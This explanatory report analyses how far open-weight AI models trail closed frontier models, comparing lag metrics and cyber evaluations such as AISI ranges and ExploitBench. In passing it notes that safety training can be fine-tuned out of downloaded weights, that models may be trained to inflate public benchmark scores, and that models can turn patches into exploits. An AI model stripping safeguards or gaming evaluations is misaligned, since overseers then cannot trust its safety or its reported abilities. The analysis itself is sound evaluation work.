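# Who Sets the Pace at Which Open-Weight AI Models Spread Frontier Capabilities

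## Open weights, the frontier and what it means to set the pace

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or that of a licensed partner. The most capable models have mostly been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same scores some months later, though the length of the delay depends a good deal on how it is measured. The cause of the delay is harder to establish. The spread of new abilities into downloadable models may depend on one publisher, with China's DeepSeek an obvious candidate, or it may continue at much the same speed if that publisher stops releasing them.

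### What a download permits

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns an input into a useful output. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access that a developer can grant. At the most restrictive level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next three are a chat application, an API (a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), and an API that also lets the customer fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. At these four levels the developer keeps control of the file, and the model counts as closed. The fifth level is an open-weight release, in which the developer hands over the file. The two most open levels add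 the training code and data, one with restrictions on use and the other without.

Most publishers release only the weights, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name than "open source". Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases for its September 2026 survey. None supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Licences differ too. *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a newsletter survey of new releases (Brand and Lambert, 2026), lists DeepSeek's latest model under the MIT licence and one from the American start-up Reflection under Apache 2.0, both of which allow almost any use. Amazon wrote its own licence for its Ergo model. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter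 model*, users may run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, within an acceptable-use policy.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep prompts and documents on their own computers and fine-tune the model without access to the developer's machines. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings. The developer can no longer log or screen requests to a downloaded copy, or close an abuser's account. Both open and closed models can be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the owner of a copy can train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues judge such safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models, and add that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

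Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips in its most compressed version and 16 GPUs at full precision, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Someone without that equipment has to rent the model from a hosting company or use a smaller one that is further behind. In Mozilla's chart, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

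A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete the model from its site, which hinders casual misuse, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain, and the developer cannot force fixes onto them. A developer has more control over its own paid service. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would route requests for V4-Pro on its paid service to a newer model, V4.1-Flash, until V4.1-Pro launched. But anyone who downloaded V4-Pro can keep running it.

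### The publishers

By early December 2026 these were the main publishers of large open-weight models:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou: V4.1-Flash, with public weights. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* dates its latest update to 17 October.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI: GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index in mid-October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.
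- Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro, on sale as a service since November. Amazon (2026) counted it among open-weight models on 1 December.
- Alibaba: Qwen4-Max, which it previewed in November with no stated plan to publish the weights. In August it had promised those of Qwen3.8-Max, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* recounts.
- Tencent: Hy4. The preview's weights have been public since August, and OhmyNews reported in mid-November that Tencent had promised the final version's.
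- Xiaomi, the phone maker: MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with public weights by 20 October, in Brand and Lambert's survey.
- MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong: by June 2026 it was shipping open models close behind the closed frontier, according to Bulatov (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.
- Mistral, of France: Mistral Large 4, open-weight in Amazon's comparison.
- Nvidia, the chip maker: Nemotron 3.5 Super, a mid-sized model that came out by 20 October with most of its training data, as Brand and Lambert note.
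- Reflection: Beam 1.0, which Brand and Lambert called in October the strongest American open model under a permissive licence.
- Amazon: Ergo, with public weights since 1 December.
- Meta: Muse Spark Open, open-weight in Amazon's comparison. Meta's earlier Llama models were the most prominent open-weight family until January 2025, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.
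- OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, its first open weights since 2019. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is closed.

DeepSeek's place on this list is awkward because V4.1-Flash is the smallest model of its new family and the larger V4.1-Pro has been pending since September. On 8 November, 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, took the Pro model to be in quiet testing on live users. A developer who sent requests to V4-Pro had seen it pass 32 of the 50 tasks in his private test set, against 24 for the August version. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's own notice said that V4-Pro requests had been going to V4.1-Flash for weeks, so he may have measured the Flash model. On 2 December, 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* still named V4.1-Flash as the model behind DeepSeek's large-scale traffic.

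### Release lag, current lag and score gap

The frontier on any test is the best score that a released model has reached by a given date. Models that a developer keeps private do not count.

Let S(m) be the score of an open-weight model m on a stated test, date(m) the day its weights came out, and T(s) the release date of the earliest closed model that scores s or more. Then

release lag of m = date(m) − T(S(m))

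The current lag puts today's date in place of date(m), with m now the best open-weight model available:

current lag = today − T(S(m))

The score gap leaves time out altogether. It is the best closed score minus the best open-weight score on the same date.

Bulatov applies the release-lag formula to the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. In his June 2026 data, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5 from the American developer Anthropic, scored 60. A headline could therefore report either a release lag of 3.4 months or a score gap of nine points.

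In an invented example, an open-weight model matches a closed one 64 days after the closed model's release. Its release lag is 64 days and stays fixed. If it is still the best open-weight model 29 days later, the current lag is 93 days, counted from the closed model's release, and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Meanwhile, the score gap widens only if a closed developer releases something better.

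The distinction matters when someone quotes an average. Suppose a new open-weight record arrives every 60 days, each with a release lag of 64 days. The current lag then climbs from 64 days to 124 before the next record brings it down again, and it averages 94. Both averages are correct, but a person who checks on a random day will find open models, on average, about a month further behind than the average release lag suggests.

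The answer also depends on the choice of test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On that index, the count therefore starts with the release of Opus 5.5. On one software-engineering test in Amazon's comparison, Kimi outscored every closed model shown, so the formula has no earlier date to count from. The end date also needs care, because when Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's paid service, he still described it as "soon-to-be" open weight. A count that ends on the day the service opened omits the wait until the weights could be downloaded.

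Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* estimated the average gap at three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. Epoch AI lists a May 2026 estimate of four months, or eight points. If closed models improve faster, the same gap in points amounts to fewer months.

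The lag gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed developer whose model can do this can restrict accounts and warn software makers. Once a downloadable model can do it too, those controls no longer limit who can use the ability, so software makers have the months in between to get faster at shipping fixes. For users, the lag mostly means a weaker model at a lower price. In Mozilla's September figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the price. For policymakers, the lag matters in assessing what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that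 a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small additions can accumulate into a large total. The lag also affects whether controls on a single country's or company's releases would gain any time. Brand and Lambert report that in October China's commerce ministry proposed government pre-approval before companies share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology.

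### Best, most used and pace-setting

People who say that a developer leads open-weight AI may mean that it has the best model, that its models are the most used, or that other developers' models would come later without it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Which model is best depends on the test and the date. In October 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranked first among them on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In Amazon's comparison of 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but lost to it on tasks that Amazon had drawn from its own businesses.

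How widely a model is used depends on its price, size and licence as much as on its scores. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash drew the most traffic in the second week of November on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. It had not been the top open model on the Artificial Analysis index the month before. A year earlier, Qwen was the most downloaded model family in the world, though Understanding AI pointed out that its largest model was not open-weight. Adoption can also be concentrated among a few publishers when ability is not. Interconnects, the newsletter for which Brand and Lambert write, describes a field with far more publishers than the closed market but "brutally concentrated" adoption.

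A developer is a pace-setter if the open-weight frontier would have advanced later without its releases. High scores and heavy traffic don't show this on their own. If a rival would have released an equal model two weeks after the leader, the leader brought the frontier forward by two weeks. A company in third place may matter more if the companies ahead of it learned their methods from its papers and weights. Most releases do not advance the frontier. Of the 324 open models that Bulatov tracked, only 23 beat every earlier open model.

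The removal test puts a number on the claim by deleting a developer's models from the record, finding the best remaining open-weight score on each date, and computing the lag again. The longer the lag becomes, the more the pace appears to depend on that developer. Amazon's figures, most of which come from its own runs, allow a small trial on scores alone. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on DeepSWE with 77.9. Without Moonshot, the best would be Ergo at 74.2, still above Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On Terminal-Bench Science, a harder test for all of them, the same deletion cuts the best open-weight score from 35.7 to 21.3. Ergo came out only that day, and before it the next open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.3, with 69.5 on DeepSWE and 5.7 on Terminal-Bench Science. The result of a removal test can therefore change with the benchmark and from one day to the next.

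A deeper weakness is that the removal test deletes one developer and leaves the others exactly as they were. Without the leader, rivals might have worked harder or published sooner, in which case the test overstates the leader's importance. They might also have been slower, because they build on what the leader publishes. Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in their training, according to Brand and Lambert, yet removing DeepSeek in the test leaves every Nemotron at its original date and score. Understanding AI credits DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model of January 2025, with having "sparked a renaissance" of open-weight work among Chinese companies. If that is right, some of the models that would take DeepSeek's place in the recomputed record would not have existed without it.

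## General capability indices: how many months behind

A removal test needs scores that stay comparable over several years, and no single benchmark provides them. Developers lose interest in a test once every new model scores near the top, and the tests that replace it are so hard that older models score close to zero. Estimates of the general lag therefore mostly use indices that combine many benchmarks. For the first half of 2026, these estimates range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts calculate the lag.

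### One scale for models that took different tests

The ECI works like an exam system in which pupils sit different papers. Raw marks don't compare, because some papers are harder, but enough pupils sit two or more papers for an examiner to work out how much harder. Statisticians call this approach item response theory. Epoch AI gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, both on the same scale. The score that a model should get on a benchmark then depends on the distance between the two numbers:

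expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope differs between benchmarks, and where it is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so the institute looks for the values that together most closely reproduce all its benchmark results.

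Suppose test A has a difficulty of 140 and test B a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.2. One model takes only test A and scores 88%. Another takes only test B and scores 27%. Solving the formula for ability puts the first model at about 150 and the second at about 145, so the first is about five points ahead even though the two have no test in common. The difficulties come from the scores of other models that took both tests. For instance, a model that scores 50% on test A would score about 12% on test B.

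The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Scores also change as new results come in. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table, about 15 points below GPT-5. In the May 2026 table it scored 140.6, about nine points below. The later table uses more test results and gives each model a single score for all its settings, while the earlier one scored some settings separately. The revision of almost six points is large compared with the average gap between open and closed models, which is seven or eight points.

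The lag can be read from a plot of index scores over time, with one line for the best score any model had reached by each date and another for the best open-weight score. The vertical distance between the lines is the score gap, and the horizontal distance is the lag, or how long open-weight models took to reach a given score after the frontier did.

### Three months, then four

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which covers January 2023 to October 2025, puts the average horizontal distance at 3.5 months across every ECI level that both lines had reached. The headline figure is three months, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average vertical distance is seven points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 needed about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the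 best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

For its newer estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, though there is no interval for that figure. The average score gap was eight points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

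The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. The institute resamples its benchmark results at random, so that some appear twice and others drop out, refits the whole index, and repeats this many times. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these refits, even if it trails in all the others. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

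DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, shows where the extra months come from. Its ECI score was 146.5, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025. By score alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 260 days behind on 1 January 2026, counting from o3's release. But the margins of error on both scores are several points wide. If the refits can't distinguish DeepSeek-V3.2 from o3, or from any other model released before GPT-5, the lag is counted from GPT-5's release on 7 August and is 147 days.

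The eight-point score gap also fits a lag of six months better than one of four. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Four months is a reasonable estimate of how long ago closed developers pulled clearly ahead of today's open-weight models, but it is too short as an estimate of how long open-weight models take to reach a given score.

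Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one, but these numbers are too rough to show that it grew. The 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the earlier interval for the gap in points contains the entire later one. The earlier average also covers almost three years, in which the gap ranged from zero to more than a year, while the later one covers five months. The calculation changed too, from an average over levels to an average over days.

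### Counting by release and by era

Bulatov's *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives shorter lags for recent models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The longest release lag in its series is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3, which matched it in December 2024. The shortest is 2.2 months, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched it in April 2026. Recent record-setting open models have mostly come out 2 to 3.5 months after the closed models they matched.

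The shorter lags are partly a result of the method. A new open-weight record usually passes several levels at once, and a release lag counts only the highest, which closed models had reached most recently. In the earlier example, with a record every 60 days and a release lag of 64 days, closed models had reached the level just above the old record nearly 124 days before the new open model did. If closed models improve steadily, the average lag over all the levels is 94 days. Both of Epoch AI's estimates are closer to this longer average.

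Bulatov's shortest lag also depends on which version of the index he used. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from 30 April, gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, so on those scores DeepSeek V4 Pro set no record and would not appear in the series. Bulatov used version 4.1, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks above every earlier open-weight model. By late September, as Tom's Hardware notes, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3, which has a different set of tests. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which, like the ECI, uses item response theory and charts open-weight and closed models over time.

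In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single index for all years. They say that people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and that it is of little use once those models have mastered it. They therefore split the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era they chose a few tests, scaled each so that the era's best result was 100, and averaged the scores. They ran most of the tests themselves, serving the open-weight models with the software and hardware in use when those models came out.

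In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model beat that score until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and its May 2025 update closed the gap after 8.5 months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

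Three data points are thin evidence for that conclusion. The analysts measure catch-up time in each era from the first important closed model, and they choose which model that is. They date the agent era from Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 did better on the analysts' own tests. Starting from GPT-5.2 shortens the catch-up time from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. An open model that catches up with the first model of an era may also still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 came out, Opus 4.5 was already about eight points below the best closed model in Epoch AI's table.

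A fourth method compares the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at it half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, Tom's Hardware reports. In the same fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag would be shrinking quickly. These figures are Mozilla's own computations, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

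### Why the same model can be three or ten months behind

Three of these analyses include DeepSeek V3, so it shows how much the choice of index matters. On Bulatov's data, it was 9.8 months behind at its release in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as equal to GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old, with 94.1 points against GPT-4o's 95.5. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, DeepSeek V3 scores 132.3, above both GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first closed model with a higher score is o1-mini, which makes the lag 105 days, or three and a half months.

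The tests explain much of this. Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index uses hard benchmarks from 2026, on which all 2024 models score low. *How far behind is open-source AI?* itself warns that the order of the earliest models is noisy for this reason. The SemiAnalysis composite for that era has the opposite problem. It includes school-level word problems and short programming exercises, which the best models of late 2024 had nearly mastered, so models of different ability can get almost the same score. The ECI links easy and hard tests through the models that took both, so it is the most suitable of the three for comparing models across years.

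DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also account for some of the disagreement about the trend. The lag in Bulatov's series peaks with V3 on 26 December 2024 and falls afterwards. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and reached many of the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Open-weight models therefore appear to be catching up if the trend line starts at V3, but can easily appear to be falling behind if it starts at R1.

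#### Levels that no open-weight model has reached

A release lag measures how long open-weight models took to match a capability level that closed models had already reached. It leaves out the levels that open-weight models have not matched. The longest lags may be among these, so an estimate based only on matched levels can be too low.

Epoch AI's October 2025 average has this problem because it covers only the capability levels that open-weight models had already reached. The highest-scoring open-weight model at the time was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 144 in April, and GPT-5 was at 150. Open-weight models had therefore gone roughly six months without matching o3, twice the headline figure, and the average left out that gap entirely.

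The gap looked bigger than it was because the institute had too few test results to score newer models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, as it pointed out at the time. In its May 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B of July 2025 has 145.8 points, well above R1 but below o3's 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also below o3. On outright scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026 with 148.2 points, 286 days after o3's release. The October average had left out this wait.

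The day-by-day method handles this better because it averages the current lag, including waits that haven't ended. But it counts only from the lowest level that open-weight models have yet to reach, and the newest closed models may be well above that level.

The same thing happens whenever someone matches a model at its own level and reports the result as the distance to the frontier. GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months in June 2026 did not reflect Claude Fable 5's nine-point lead, and nobody could know then how long Fable 5 would stay that far ahead. Kimi K3 came within three points of it the next month, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the 3.4-month figure would have been just as correct if no such model had appeared.

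#### Public tests and private ones

Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. It suspects that open-weight developers work harder at raising scores on public tests. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can do this without copying any questions, by building many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's and training the model on them.

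Open-weight models have recently lagged closed models by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. These figures measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each 5% mark on a benchmark's scale. They draw on about 110 such crossings and include models up to DeepSeek V4. On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

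A difference of almost a factor of two is hard to dismiss, but training for the test may not explain all of it. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so somebody has to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a mark first. In this count, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and people overruled some of them. Two other problems would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, which may have raised closed models' scores.

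Open-weight models may lag further behind on real work than they do even on the private tests. Large closed developers have more business customers, so they get more feedback on tasks that no benchmark covers. No one knows how many months this adds to the lag.

#### Closed models that are finished but not released

Epoch AI's other reason is that an index covers only models with enough public results. Closed developers don't always release their best model, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer holds back a finished model for some months, the lag is measured from a later date and looks shorter than the actual distance between the developers.

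The delay between the end of training and release can be as long as the lag itself. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026 and count 114 days from then to the release of Fable. Counting from the end of training would add almost four months to the lag of any open-weight model that matched Fable. Their finding that catch-up times have fallen would still hold, because the delay was longer in the first era than it is now. A fair comparison would also require knowing how long Moonshot or Z.ai keeps a finished model before publishing the weights.

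The release date is still the right starting point for measuring when an ability becomes available to everybody, but it is too late a starting point for measuring how far one laboratory's research is ahead of another's.

### What one number leaves out

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts that recent open-weight models are strong but objects to summing them up in one score. He writes there that they are "very far behind" on a few tests unlike anything in their training, including WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. He also finds them weaker in daily use. They handle long inputs less well, and people who use them as coding agents have to clear the models' working memory and start afresh more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

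An average lag can hide large differences between tests. If open-weight models are one month behind on nine tests and 31 months behind on the tenth, the average lag is four months, though no single test shows that lag. The ECI's formula also reduces each model's ability to a single number. A model that is excellent at routine programming and poor at unfamiliar problems gets a number somewhere in between, depending on which tests people happened to run on it.

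Kimi K3, for example, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published at its launch, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those tests, so they probably favor Kimi K3. Fable 5 still led on most of them, but an analyst could rank either model first by picking a few tests and reporting the scores accurately.

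The main argument for composites is that a developer can train for one test much more easily than for forty. The gap measured on a single benchmark can also change by months when one model happens to suit it. A composite can add new tests as old ones saturate, and it can score models that never took the same test. Lambert grants that open-weight models look unexpectedly strong on "countless random benchmarks" and that they are not a fundamentally different class of model. WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 alone would overstate how far behind they are.

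A composite index is the better choice for tracking the general lag over several years, but it is a poor guide to the lag in any one skill. For example, a software company that wants to know when open-weight models will be able to attack its products learns little from an average that includes mathematics and science questions.

A composite index also lags when models start to do a new kind of work, because someone first has to write tests for it. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. SemiAnalysis similarly describes eras in which a closed developer jumps ahead and the others then work out how it was done. Lambert's argument helps explain how he can call the evidence for recent open-weight models fairly unequivocal in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) and still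 expect the American closed developers to draw ahead.

The SemiAnalysis team has the same doubts about its own numbers. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the team's composite, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model, such as Claude Code, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect stand-in for real work.

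## Cyber evaluations that report a lag in months

At least four organisations have tested models' cyber skills separately from their other abilities and expressed the results as a lag in months. Their estimates for 2026 open-weight models range from four to about seven months. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other two are Epoch AI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm.

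### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was AISI's first public estimate of the lag, although the institute had tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. The estimate covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out.

AISI uses two kinds of test. One is a narrow task, which checks a single skill, such as cryptography, finding flaws in a web application, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in this comparison, 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight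 suit an expert with more than ten. Every model got five attempts at each task. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which caps how long the model can work on a problem.

The score is the average success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February, at all four difficulty levels. That is a release lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI uses these 70 tasks from a suite of 96 to allow comparisons with older models. When it ran the full suite with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the result does not depend on the tight token limit.

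A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Specialists build a simulated network with weaknesses, and the model, which starts with access to the network, must complete a series of steps in order. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines across four sections of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and compared the average number of steps completed.

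On this range GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was below the closed frontier on cyber. AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

AISI's overall estimate is a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. A closed model that beat V4-Pro on the range had been out for seven months, so V4-Pro's lag there was at least that long. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without a new model release.

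In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months, longer than either lag on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months on the range is consistent with the 2025 results, so the evidence for a narrowing gap comes mostly from the narrow tasks. That evidence also depends partly on when the lag is measured. Closed models had reached V4-Pro's level on those tasks in November. If no other open-weight model beat V4-Pro before GLM-5.2 came out, the current lag had grown to almost seven months by the day before that release, and a measurement in early June would have shown little change from 2025.

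The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

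AISI compared models at equal numbers of tokens, so the lag doesn't account for these price differences. One Opus 4.5 run on a range costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. At equal spending, the lag would probably be shorter on any task where repeated attempts help. AISI also thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

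### CAISI's scale and ExploitBench

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, also compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and judges their cyber capabilities similar. It gives no figure in months, but GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag is again about four months.

The agreement is useful because CAISI worked differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, then reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. That largely rules out a badly configured host as the cause of a low score. Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it fits the scale to individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points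 lower solves it about 9% of the time.

The cyber scale draws on four benchmarks. Cybench and CVE-Bench are older, and CAISI has results on them for earlier models. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The fourth, ExploitBench, has become the most quoted.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 milestones, from early ones such as reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of available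 milestones that a model reaches across all 41 flaws, so a model can score well above zero without producing a complete exploit. The benchmark doesn't test the search for new flaws, because the model starts with a known flaw and its patch.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive challenges, against 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview date from April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2.

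CAISI ran these tests with the three closed models' system-level safeguards switched off, which the public versions don't allow. A lag measured from one of these models starts on its release date, but ordinary customers may never have been able to use every ability the test measured. For them, the open-weight release can be the first chance to use such an ability.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

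In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a week after its launch and shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the strongest US models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
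| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

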